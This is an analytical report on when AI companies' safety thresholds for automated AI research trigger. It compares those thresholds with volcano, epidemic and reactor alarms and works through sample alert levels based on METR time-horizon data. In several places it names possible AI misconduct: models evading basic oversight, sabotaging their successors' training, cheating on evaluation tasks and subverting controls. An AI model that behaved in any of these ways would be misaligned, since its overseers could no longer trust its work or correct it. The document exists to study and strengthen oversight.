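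Alarms tuned to past eruptions can become less reliable when a volcano changes. The summit of Piton de la Fournaise collapsed in 2007, and its deep magma supply changed from 2016. *Changes in the Long-Term Geophysical Eruptive Precursors at Piton de la Fournaise* reports that the warning signs then differed in strength, length and timing, which led to some false alerts and some late ones.

Steam explosions like those at Ontake and Whakaari remain especially difficult to forecast. *Understanding and forecasting sudden explosive eruptions*, a 2025 review, concludes that nobody can yet forecast the time, place, size and style of such an eruption together. According to the review, forecasting the time alone is more promising, because a pattern in the tremor at Whakaari could give the date to within a few days.

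### Shortening the response or slowing the hazard

When growth is steady, halving the response time limits growth before the response takes effect as much as doubling the doubling time does. In the epidemic example, cutting the response time from 10 days to 5 would reduce that growth from tenfold to about threefold. Measures that lengthened the doubling time from 3 days to 6 would do the same, if they were already in place when cases reached the alert level.

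Reactor designers both shorten the response and slow the hazard. Automatic trips cut the response to seconds, and delayed neutrons and negative feedback keep the power from rising too far in that time. Alarms on how fast power is rising also show when the available time is shrinking. Health officials can slow an epidemic, but they cannot automate most of the response, because people have to find the cases and agree to the measures.

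Nobody can slow a volcano's progress toward eruption. An alarm 40 minutes beforehand gives enough time to keep hikers off a summit and redirect aircraft, but not to evacuate the towns around Vesuvius. If an evacuation takes longer than the warning time, D/(1 − r), it will not finish in time if it starts when the alert goes out, however accurate the forecast. People then have to leave earlier, on weaker evidence, or stay out of the most dangerous areas permanently.

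## The thresholds AI companies use for automated AI research

If AI research speeds itself up, its doubling time will shrink, and AI companies will need to strengthen their safeguards well before automation is complete. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have each defined levels of automation that require stronger safeguards. The companies set these thresholds themselves, measure their own progress towards them and can change them without a regulator's approval. On November 10, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had met its threshold.

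### Google's levels and alert thresholds

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) covers Google DeepMind's most capable models. It sets two critical capability levels for AI research, at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without added safeguards. A model reaches the acceleration level once people have used it to speed up AI development and progress has become substantially faster than in the past, though Google does not put a number on "substantially". It reaches the automation level when it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same total cost.

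Both levels call for protection against theft of the model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief could copy and run. Google recommends security level 3 for acceleration and level 4 for automation, on a scale from the research organization RAND. It also requires a safety case, an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before it releases such a model or uses it internally for high-risk work such as automating AI research. Google does not require a safety case for further development, so it could keep training a more capable successor before finishing one.

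Google sets an alert threshold "marginally earlier" than each critical level, to catch a model that might reach that level before the next full assessment. Google does this assessment before it first releases a new frontier model, and repeats it for later versions if their capabilities have grown enough to matter. The margin therefore has to cover the progress between two assessments, but the framework gives no figure for the margin.

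When a model crosses an alert threshold, Google's staff assess how close it is to the critical level and draw up a response plan. Most plans will consist of added safeguards. But if the staff judge that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, the plan may include moving the alert threshold. Google may also adjust the threshold or test more often if progress is too fast for the margin below the critical level to be adequate.

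Moving a badly placed alert level is reasonable, and reactor engineers also recheck their calculations after an unexpected test result. The weakness is that the company that decides whether an alert was premature would also have to pay for the safeguards. Unless the company publishes the margin between the alert level and the danger point, outsiders cannot tell whether a change has widened or narrowed it.

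In the same version, Google added a lower level for stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches this level when it understands its surroundings and can get around basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control. Google then periodically assesses the risk of misalignment, including from internal use, and adds safeguards if it finds the risk unacceptable. This level is closer to an early alert than the thresholds just below the critical levels are, but it tracks a model's ability to evade oversight rather than the pace of research.

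### Anthropic's two triggers

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes two ways to meet the company's threshold for automated research. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8 and was still current on December 2, when Anthropic (2026) last updated the policy's web page.

One trigger is full substitution, where Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five).

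The other threshold is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has several conditions. Anthropic must see, or expect to see, AI capabilities improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. That rate must also be twice the fastest that Anthropic has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation, rather than more staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. And the trend must seem likely to bring still greater acceleration if it continues.

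Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, companies use three times as much computing power each year and their methods become three times as efficient, which together have the same effect as a ninefold increase in computing power. At double the rate, the effect after one year would be that of an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). Making researchers twice as productive would not necessarily double the rate, because progress also depends on computing power and other inputs.

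At the threshold, Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of its models' alignment, and risk reports with outside review. Its recommendations for the industry go further and include protection against the best-resourced states and a company's own staff, including the chief executive. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations on its own.

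The policy requires Anthropic to delay development in only two competitive situations. Anthropic must delay if it has or will soon have a model that meets the threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. That delay lasts until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It must also delay if every competitor at that level has strong safety measures and Anthropic's are weaker. It may pause in other cases but has not promised to.

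A separate threshold covers misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings. It applies when people rely heavily on AI systems that have extensive access and could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects this to matter first inside AI companies, where models could manipulate the training of their successors. Since that could happen while people still do much of the research, this threshold may be reached before the one for automated research.

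### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework has two levels for what it calls AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. At that level, OpenAI requires stronger security.

OpenAI classes a model as Critical if it meets either of two indicators. The leading indicator is an AI agent that is better than human research scientists. The lagging indicator is a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, with that pace kept up for several months. OpenAI is supposed to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards for a Critical model.

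The lagging indicator would come very late. If "several months" means four, OpenAI would have made as much progress as in 20 months at the 2024 pace by the time it confirmed that the indicator had been met.

| Company | Threshold for faster research | Threshold for automation |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Progress substantially faster than historical rates | Can do the work of any team improving AI capabilities, at comparable cost |
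| Anthropic | Twice the earlier rate of progress, with automation plausibly a substantial cause | Can replace all research scientists and engineers, within a factor of five on cost |
| OpenAI | Critical: five times the 2024 pace, for several months | High: like a mid-career engineer assisting every researcher. Critical: better than human research scientists |

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had met a different goal, an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI did not say there whether its systems had reached High or Critical for self-improvement. A system that can finish a few days' skilled work may not be far below the High level, even though an intern sounds less capable than a mid-career engineer.

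In August, OpenAI moved work on its Astra model into more secure research environments because of preliminary evidence that the model might have Critical capabilities in cybersecurity, another part of the framework. If OpenAI treated uncertain evidence of self-improvement the same way, the alert would come earlier than if it waited for months of faster progress.

### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, set a margin in effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in method. Anthropic was to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and at least every three months. The tests had to give a warning while a model had at most a sixth of the effective compute of a dangerous one.

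The buffer was larger than the fourfold step between tests, so a model just below the warning level at one test would still be short of the danger point at the next. The time this allowed depended on the pace of progress. At the ninefold annual growth in Anthropic's later example, a model would take nearly ten months to cross a sixfold buffer. Waiting three months for the next test would leave almost seven to respond. If progress were twice as fast, the model would cross the buffer in about five months, leaving about two to respond after the same wait.

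Anthropic replaced the figure with informal estimates in its October 2024 policy. In a review of its first year under the previous policy, Anthropic (2026) admitted that its tests in one domain had not been explicitly designed to establish the buffer. It could not confidently predict how capable a model would become with six times the effective compute, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. Anthropic thought this posed little risk while capabilities rose smoothly, but said quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

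Anthropic had a legitimate reason to distrust the number six, because it had no equivalent of the accident simulations that reactor engineers use to calculate a margin. But uncertainty does not require removing the margin. When reactor engineers have too little data for a precise estimate, they use a cautious bounding value. Anthropic could have made the buffer wider, though this would have caused more false alarms.

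Anthropic also came to regard one of its own thresholds as too low. Its 2023 policy would have required stronger safeguards once a model could copy itself and adapt without human help. A year later, Anthropic decided that this ability, at the level it had first considered, did not justify those safeguards. It turned the threshold into a checkpoint that prompted more testing and faster preparation of safeguards. This was a sensible correction because it kept the early alert but tied it to less demanding actions.

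The 2024 revision also lengthened the maximum interval between full assessments from three months to six. Anthropic explained that the shorter interval had forced teams to put frequent testing ahead of good testing. Better tests reduce measurement error, but a longer interval adds to the response time.

### From entry-level researchers to a doubled rate of progress

Anthropic's 2024 policy introduced a threshold for automated AI research, and in March 2025 the company split it in two. A model would meet the lower threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, and the higher one if it could dramatically accelerate AI development.

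In February 2026, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold, but wrote that being confident of this was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it liked. Anthropic had therefore promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every later frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. This was a good way to handle an unreliable measurement, since Anthropic would write the report even if it wrongly concluded that a model was below the threshold.

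Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original version committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends to the industry. Anthropic's reason is that if a careful company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

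The current version of Anthropic's policy has no threshold for automating entry-level research. Its threshold for misaligned AI systems covers some of the same danger, but the lowest threshold for the pace of research itself is now a doubling. Anthropic writes that it "may be sensible" to add thresholds that come earlier or are easier to measure, with less demanding safeguards, but it has not yet added any.

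Anthropic then revised the definition of the remaining threshold twice. In April it specified that doubling refers to the rate of progress, not to researchers' productivity. In July it ruled out cases in which AI makes research much faster than it would otherwise be, but overall progress is steady or slowing. For example, if a shortage of computing power halved the pace of progress and AI tools then doubled it, progress would be no faster than before, so Anthropic would not count the threshold as met.

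The July change makes sense if the danger is an intelligence explosion, since progress that is not speeding up gives less reason to expect one. It makes less sense if the danger is that AI does most of the research while people check little of it, which could happen at any pace of progress.

### Anthropic's readings from August to November 2026

Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research no longer help much, because its models score close to the maximum. Partly for this reason, according to a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company kept its assessment of the risk at "low" but with less conviction than before. Anthropic has had to rely more on evidence about the speed of research, which is harder to interpret.

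| Date in 2026 | Reading |
|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's risk report, on models up to July 15: research is faster, but by less than a factor of 2 |
| September | Anthropic: Claude Mythos 5.1 does not meet the threshold |
| November 2 | Anthropic's amended share prospectus: it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| November 5 | METR: progress is about twice as fast as before |
| November 9 | Anthropic: Claude Mythos 5.2 does not meet the threshold, but this is uncertain |
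| November 10 | Anthropic's second amendment: it has met the threshold |

The public version of the August report was more reassuring than the private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's private central estimate of the acceleration was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR, which read the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its leading indicators.

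METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but called it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not.

Outside evaluators had much less evidence for assessing the September release of Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, its more tightly safeguarded version. METR (2026) based its preliminary assessment mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It also ran a small number of its own tests over ten business days. In one, the model had to carry out open-ended research and write a report. Another was a constrained version of a contest to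 train a small language model quickly. The assessment was a useful check on Anthropic's reasoning, but not much of an independent measurement of how fast the company's research was moving.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes METR's later, more detailed assessment of Anthropic. Over 11 weeks, a small team reviewed internal data on models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team found that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration in progress. It tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to AI, which would easily count as "substantially attributable" under Anthropic's policy.

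In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's public findings that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but was giving her own opinion, and she had not seen the unredacted evidence.

### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic based its November 10 announcement on its general pace of progress and the capabilities it expects future models to have, rather than on the performance of an existing model. The day before, it had published the system card, or safety report, for Mythos 5.2, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5.2. It judged there that this model did not meet the threshold and that full substitution for its researchers did not seem close. Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, because the system card is about a single model and the announcement is about the direction of the company's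 research.

A trigger based on expectation can give earlier warning, just as a forecast of a river's crest can. Benchmarks show an acceleration only after researchers have done the faster work and trained the resulting models. Anthropic acknowledges in its filing that much of its evidence comes from "lagging indicators".

However, outsiders cannot check the forecast, because Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. According to Zinner, Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment included forecasts for future models. Anthropic said it made the redactions to avoid helping competitors.

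It is also uncertain what the announcement requires, whereas a reactor operator who declares an emergency already has a list of people to call. The policy requires a full outside review of any significantly redacted risk report that covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automated research. But Anthropic based its decision on the progress it expected, and says its newest released model does not cross the threshold. In its November filing, the company was still "evaluating the implications."

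### OpenAI's 3.1 agent-workdays

OpenAI also reported that by mid-August 2026, its research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. A workday here is eight hours, so this is about the same as one agent running around the clock for each day that a person worked. Before June, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked.

Spending rose too. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher, ranked by use of agents, was using more than $600 of computing a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. OpenAI recorded more experiments per active experimenter in August than in any month since it began counting in January 2025, although it also had more computing power.

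Research isn't necessarily 3.1 times as fast, because an hour of an agent's running time may produce more or less than an hour of a person's work, and some of the agent's time is wasted. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning remained a tiny part of what researchers used the agents for. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' time and limit the overall pace of research.

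As an alert level, the ratio would still have one advantage over a rate of progress. A company can count running time within days, but confirming a change in the pace of AI progress would take much longer. However, OpenAI has not tied an action to any value of the ratio. The company paused some training in July after a security incident, for reasons unrelated to the ratio.

### Do the thresholds come too late?

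The thresholds AI companies use for automated AI research arguably sit close to the danger point. Anthropic says its threshold is "intended to capture the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", which is AI improving its successors in an accelerating loop. For anyone who fears that loop, its onset is already close to the danger point, and full substitution for human researchers comes later still. Neither of Anthropic's triggers allows for response time, except to the extent that the company acts on forecasts. Google sets alert thresholds earlier, but only slightly, and it defines acceleration as something that has already happened.

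Anthropic's August report covered models up to July 15, METR's review came out on November 5, and Anthropic announced on November 10 that it had met the threshold. If it had crossed the threshold by July 15, measuring and deciding took almost four months. With progress twice as fast as before, that period would have brought what previously took nearly eight months, and the response had barely begun. Most of the researchers involved thought Anthropic more likely crossed later, which would mean a shorter delay.

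In October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. A week later, it added that this had happened before.

People close to the evidence also underestimated the pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. When forecasters underestimate the pace, an alert based on their forecasts will tend to come late.

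How late the alert is depends on which danger matters most. If a shortage of computing power or good ideas soon slows AI research, a doubled pace of progress is still far from an intelligence explosion, and Anthropic's alert may have come in plenty of time or may prove to be a false alarm. If the acceleration compounds instead, Cotra calculates that a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, within a year. The security and oversight Anthropic plans could easily take that long to build. If the main danger is sabotage by models that people no longer supervise closely, the pace of progress is the wrong thing to measure.

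### Measuring a doubling

Even a well-placed threshold is of little use if nobody can tell whether a company has crossed it. METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, on either side of the threshold of 2, depending on how the analysts treat the benchmarks. The estimate falls to 1.4 when they include models from other companies.

The measured acceleration also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz explains that someone looking only at public models could see steady progress with a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models. Adding recent internal models makes the acceleration clearer and raises one estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Outsiders who see only released models will therefore tend to get the alert later than the company does.

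Mowshowitz gives METR's confidence interval for the speed-up as roughly 1.3 to 3, or a factor of about 1.5 on either side of 2. A reactor engineer would allow for an error of this size by dividing 2 by 1.5 and setting the alarm at about 1.3. Anthropic had already put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in its card for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's report, so the alarm would have gone off by then. A random error or an ordinary run of good results might also have set it off much earlier.

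Before the summer, METR had judged in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February 2026 edition, that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. The risk may still have been very low, but a company that cannot show it is below a threshold has a reason to start preparing, as Anthropic did when it wrote sabotage reports for models it believed were below the threshold.

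### The companies' reasons

The companies have given several reasons for setting thresholds late or defining them loosely. Anthropic argues that fixed tests can miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its most accurate tests change too often for its board to approve them in advance. The saturation of its tests supports this argument, because a test written into its policy in 2024 might have triggered long ago or stopped measuring anything useful.

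Google defends using its own progress as evidence. For a risk such as cyberattacks, outsiders may work harder than Google's testers to draw dangerous abilities out of a model, so the tests have to be conservative. For AI research, Google doesn't expect anyone to put in significantly more effort than it does, so its own rate of progress is good evidence of what its models can do. This is a fair argument that Google will not badly underestimate its models, but it doesn't help with the time lag.

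Another reason for setting an alert level late is that the response can be disruptive. Google accepts that security level 4 may slow innovation substantially, and under the cost-loss rule a more disruptive response needs stronger evidence. But that supports having several levels, with minor actions such as extra logging or an outside review at the lowest, rather than a single late one.

Anthropic's hardest argument to answer is that a company that stopped alone might lose its influence and leave the field to less careful rivals. This is a reason not to promise a pause, but it has little bearing on when a company should alert its staff, its reviewers and the public. Publishing a reading harms a company much less than stopping work, though it may reveal something to competitors, which is why Anthropic redacts so much.

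OpenAI thinks companies should be required to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. A common requirement would reduce the disadvantage of being the only company to disclose, and would let outsiders compare companies using the same measure. Outsiders currently have a ratio of working hours from OpenAI and an estimated rate of progress from Anthropic, with no way to convert one into the other.

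## A worked example of an earlier alert level for AI research

The companies don't state a warning time for their automated research thresholds. Working one out takes the same steps as working out a reactor's trip setting: choosing a quantity, fixing a danger point, estimating the response time and allowing for error. For AI research, several of the inputs have to be assumptions.

### Choosing what to measure

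In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose more than a dozen measures, from capability tests to the number of researchers a company employs. They recommend using several together because they don't expect any single measure to track automation perfectly. Toner and colleagues think the existing evidence is insufficient to measure or forecast automation, and note that outsiders depend on what companies choose to publish.

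The table compares four measures that could support an alert level. The times for the second and fourth are assumptions.

| Measure | Recent reading | Time to obtain | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Up to 27 hours for public models | At least one to two weeks | Mostly covers tasks that a computer can check |
| Share of research work led by AI | 26 percent at Anthropic in August 2026 | Days, if the company keeps records | The company decides what counts |
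| Measured speed-up | Progress at Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast as before | 11 weeks | Needs inside access and has a wide error range |
| Staff surveys | About 12 times, in informal reports from Anthropic staff | Days | Relies on impressions |

The speed-up of 1.9 comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic. The estimate's 95 percent confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

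Cotra shows that the staff's figure of 12 could describe the same acceleration, although the two figures look very different. AI capabilities depend on computing power and on better methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods have to improve roughly two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of the work done, so researchers would have to do four to nine times as much work. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises Cotra's rough estimate to ten.

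A controlled trial gives firmer evidence than a survey. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The pilot covered one task and only compared two models, so it doesn't measure the total speed-up from AI. Repeating it with each new model would show whether the gains were growing.

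The time horizon is the most practical choice for a worked example. Outsiders can measure it on released models, its trend can be extrapolated, and someone has already published a proposal to halt development at a particular horizon. Its biggest weakness is that it does not measure how well people supervise AI's work. A company would have to separately track what Chan and colleagues call the "oversight gap", the difference between the oversight that research needs and the oversight it gets.

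### METR's readings in November 2026

Kinniment and colleagues reported on November 20 that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. The best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the longest horizon had been about an hour.

Time horizons are also getting harder to measure. METR had warned in May that its earlier tasks were unreliable for measurements above 16 hours, so it needed longer ones. Timing two skilled people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of work. With 333-hour tasks, it would require 33,300 hours, or about 17 years of full-time work. An alert level close to today's horizons therefore takes less work to measure than one close to the danger point.

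Progress on work that needs judgement is less clear. Newsroom America reports that METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. The research organization Epoch AI found that capabilities had accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, and cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. A long horizon on software tasks may therefore overstate how close AI is to running a research programme.

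### A danger point of two months

Under the published proposal, OpenAI would halt when METR's 50 percent time horizon passes two months, and an independent body would do the evaluation. The reasoning is that a good researcher needs about two months, without AI, to write a paper that a leading machine learning conference would accept. At 2,000 working hours a year, two months is about 333 hours.

The proposal treats the exact number as somewhat arbitrary, and using it as the danger point is an assumption. It could be too low, because METR compares models with people who are new to a project, such as a recent hire or a freelance contractor, on self-contained tasks. An experienced researcher who spends two months on a familiar project probably gets much more done than a newcomer would in 333 hours. The number could also be too high, because a model might be able to sabotage the training of its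 successor before it could write a good paper by itself.

If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, those of public models will grow from 27 to 333 hours in about 13 months, which would be December 2027.

### Six months to respond

The table divides an assumed response time of six months into four steps.

| Step | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Test the model | 2 weeks | METR's usual minimum is one to two weeks |
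| Carry out an outside review | 3 months | METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and published a week later |
| Decide what to do | 2 weeks | Assumption |
| Put new safeguards in place | 2 months | Assumption |

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains why even the first step takes so long. METR runs a model six times on each task, about 1,000 runs in all. In theory these take about a day, but equipment breaks, some tasks need repairs, and reviewers have to check whether the model cheated. METR also lacks the staff to test every model promptly. At one point in 2026 it had not published a horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

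The first three steps add up to four months, close to the interval between Anthropic's July models and its announcement in November.

The two months allowed for new safeguards is the least reliable of these figures. That might be enough time to start logging agents' actions or to restrict what they can access. Protecting a model from theft by a well-funded state or passing a law would probably take far longer.

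### Calculating the alert level

If horizons double every 3.6 months, they would grow 3.2-fold during a six-month response (2^(6/3.6) ≈ 3.17). That puts the alert level at about 105 hours (333 ÷ 3.17). At the current pace, public models would reach that level in about seven months.

That calculation assumes no acceleration. The doubling time has already roughly halved once, from METR's older estimate of seven months. According to Lorica, METR's team at Anthropic found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. If the doubling time halved again just after the alert, to 1.8 months, horizons would grow tenfold in six months. The alert would then need to be set at about 33 hours, which is a month away at the current pace.

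It leaves no room for measurement error either. ErnestScribbler found that horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3, so allowing for a factor of two is not excessive. If models can do tasks twice as long as measured, the alert has to be set at about 17 hours. Public models have already passed that level, probably around September.

The allowance for error is needed only because the danger point refers to what models can actually do. If the danger point were defined as a reading of 333 hours on METR's scale, an error that doubled or halved every reading would cancel out.

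The next table shows how the result changes with the assumptions. Each row changes only what it mentions.

| Assumption | Alert level |
|---|---|
| Doubling every 7 months | 184 hours |
| Engineers build the safeguards during the review, so the response takes 4 months | 154 hours |
| Doubling every 3.6 months, response in 6 months | 105 hours |
| Doubling time 10 percent shorter | 92 hours |
| Testers see only public models, which come out 3 months after companies start using them | 59 hours |
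| Response takes 12 months | 33 hours |
| Doubling time halves after the alert | 33 hours |
| Doubling time halves and readings are half the true horizon | 17 hours |

A small error in the trend has little effect on the alert. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every variation of the analysis, and a change of that size would lower the alert only from 105 to 92 hours. But counting people's failed attempts at the tasks raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. If the same correction applied to METR's newer tasks, today's 27 hours would become 35 to 40, already past the 33-hour level.

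The danger point matters as much as any other input. Setting it at four months would double every figure in the table, and the most cautious alert level would be 33 hours instead of 17.

The square-root rule, which reactor engineers use to combine independent random errors, would give a less pessimistic alert level than applying both allowances in full. Because these allowances are factors, the rule has to apply to their logarithms. Acceleration lowers the alert by a factor of 3.2 and measurement error by a factor of 2, so together they would lower it by a factor of 3.8 under the rule, instead of 6.3. The alert would then be at about 27 hours, where the best public models are now. But the rule covers only random errors, and the fear about automated research is that acceleration goes one way, which would make it a bias.

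The formula also assumes that each doubling of task length adds about the same difficulty for AI. The unevenness Fithian found is mostly confined to tasks of about 2 to 30 minutes. For longer tasks, difficulty rises fairly steadily with each doubling, which supports the formula if the pattern holds for tasks of hundreds of hours.

### What the forecasting record adds

Forecasters' recent errors are a reason to leave extra margin. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress. The general public underestimated AI the most, along with superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that someone who read their "six months" as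 six to 18 months would have done well.

Todd also underestimated how fast AI would improve. He had expected it to score 32 percent on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but models reached 94 percent by September.

This record supports planning for 33 hours rather than 105, but it covers only one period of unusually fast progress, and forecasters may have adjusted since.

Some forecasts have held up better. In January 2026, Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest time horizon at the end of the year, with 20th and 80th percentiles of roughly 15 and 40 hours. By March she thought this was much too conservative. In November, METR measured a horizon of 27 hours, close to her median, but it used harder tasks, so the comparison is only approximate.

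The pace could also slow. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of an earlier update to METR's data, predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) accounts for a sizeable share of computing spending. If the doubling time returned to seven months, the alert level could be raised to 184 hours. METR's November figures show no slowdown yet.

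A separate extrapolation gives a similar date for the danger point. Mowshowitz quotes a post in which Todd extends Anthropic's figures on the share of research that AI leads. On that trend, Anthropic's models would lead its internal research by mid-2027 and could be close to fully automating it by the end of that year, about when horizons would reach 333 hours. This agreement mildly supports the arithmetic, but both methods assume that recent trends continue.

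### The price of a false alarm

If AI research soon runs short of computing power or good ideas, an alert at 17 hours will be a false alarm. How much harm that does depends on what the alert requires.

An outside review costs far less than stopping development for a month. METR's assessment of Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time for 11 weeks, or roughly half a year of one person's work, plus the time of the employees the reviewers interviewed. At an assumed $500,000 per person per year, the reviewers' work would cost about $265,000. Suppose the month-long stop would cost $1 billion.

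The cost-loss rule would give the two actions very different thresholds. Suppose also that a serious failure would cause $10 billion of damage, that a review has a 1 in 100 chance of preventing it, and that a month's halt has a 1 in 2 chance. If a failure is coming, the review prevents $100 million of damage on average, so it is worth its cost when the probability of failure is above about 0.3 percent. The halt prevents $5 billion on average and is worth its cost above 20 percent. These figures are invented. A catastrophe could do far more damage, which would lower both thresholds, but the halt would still need much stronger evidence than the review.

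Chan and colleagues suggest several other easy steps. Companies could start by recording which high-stakes decisions involve AI, how researchers spend their time, and what AI agents have permission to do. Counting incidents in which AI systems subvert their controls takes somewhat more effort, and reviewing how well human oversight has worked takes the most. Most of this would be useful even after a false alarm, because the company would know whether its staff could still check AI's work.

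Early preparation also shortens the response to later alerts. If engineers had designed the safeguards before the review began, the company might need four months instead of six.

Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly publishing only industry-wide totals, to limit what competitors learn. Such a system could cover AI's share of computing use and spending, which a company may not want to reveal on its own.

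An alert that stays on for years can also lose its meaning, as at Campi Flegrei. If the system has several levels, each with its own actions, people can still see when the situation gets worse.

### Three specimen levels

The calculated values of 17, 33 and 105 hours can serve as three alert levels. In the worst case, where the doubling time halves and the readings are half the true horizon, they would give about six months, four months and five weeks of warning, respectively. Five weeks is too short for a new review and a debate about what to do, so the company would have to approve the action for the 105-hour level in advance.

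Public models have already passed the first level, so the actions it calls for would be due now. Those actions are cheap enough for a company's safety staff to start without asking the board.

The second level includes a trigger based on the rate of change, like the second trip on a CANDU reactor. A doubling time below 2.5 months would be about 30 percent shorter than today's, a much larger change than the 10 percent produced by ErnestScribbler's variations. Evaluators would need readings from several models to confirm the change, so this trigger should supplement the one based on the horizon.

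At the third level, the company would stop training more capable models. An independent body would decide when training could resume, because a company that profits from the training should not be the only judge. That body would need legal authority or a binding contract to enforce its decision.

Switching to new test tasks can shift a reading even when the models haven't changed. Evaluators who switch should therefore publish results on both the old and new tasks for a while, so that nobody mistakes the shift for progress or uses it to lower the alert.

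The horizons in the table refer to a company's best model, including models that only its own staff can use.

| Level | Measure | Action | Decision-maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Horizon of 17 hours | Record AI's role in major decisions, researchers' use of time and agents' permissions; start designing stronger safeguards | The company's safety staff, without further approval |
| 2 | Horizon of 33 hours, or a doubling time below 2.5 months | Give outside reviewers access to internal models; report confidentially to the government; finish and test the safeguards | An outside evaluator declares the level, and the company's board must carry out the actions |
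| 3 | Horizon of 105 hours | Stop training more capable models until reviewers confirm that the safeguards work | The evaluator's reading starts the halt, and an independent body decides when it ends |

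## Where the three precedents fail for AI research and where they hold

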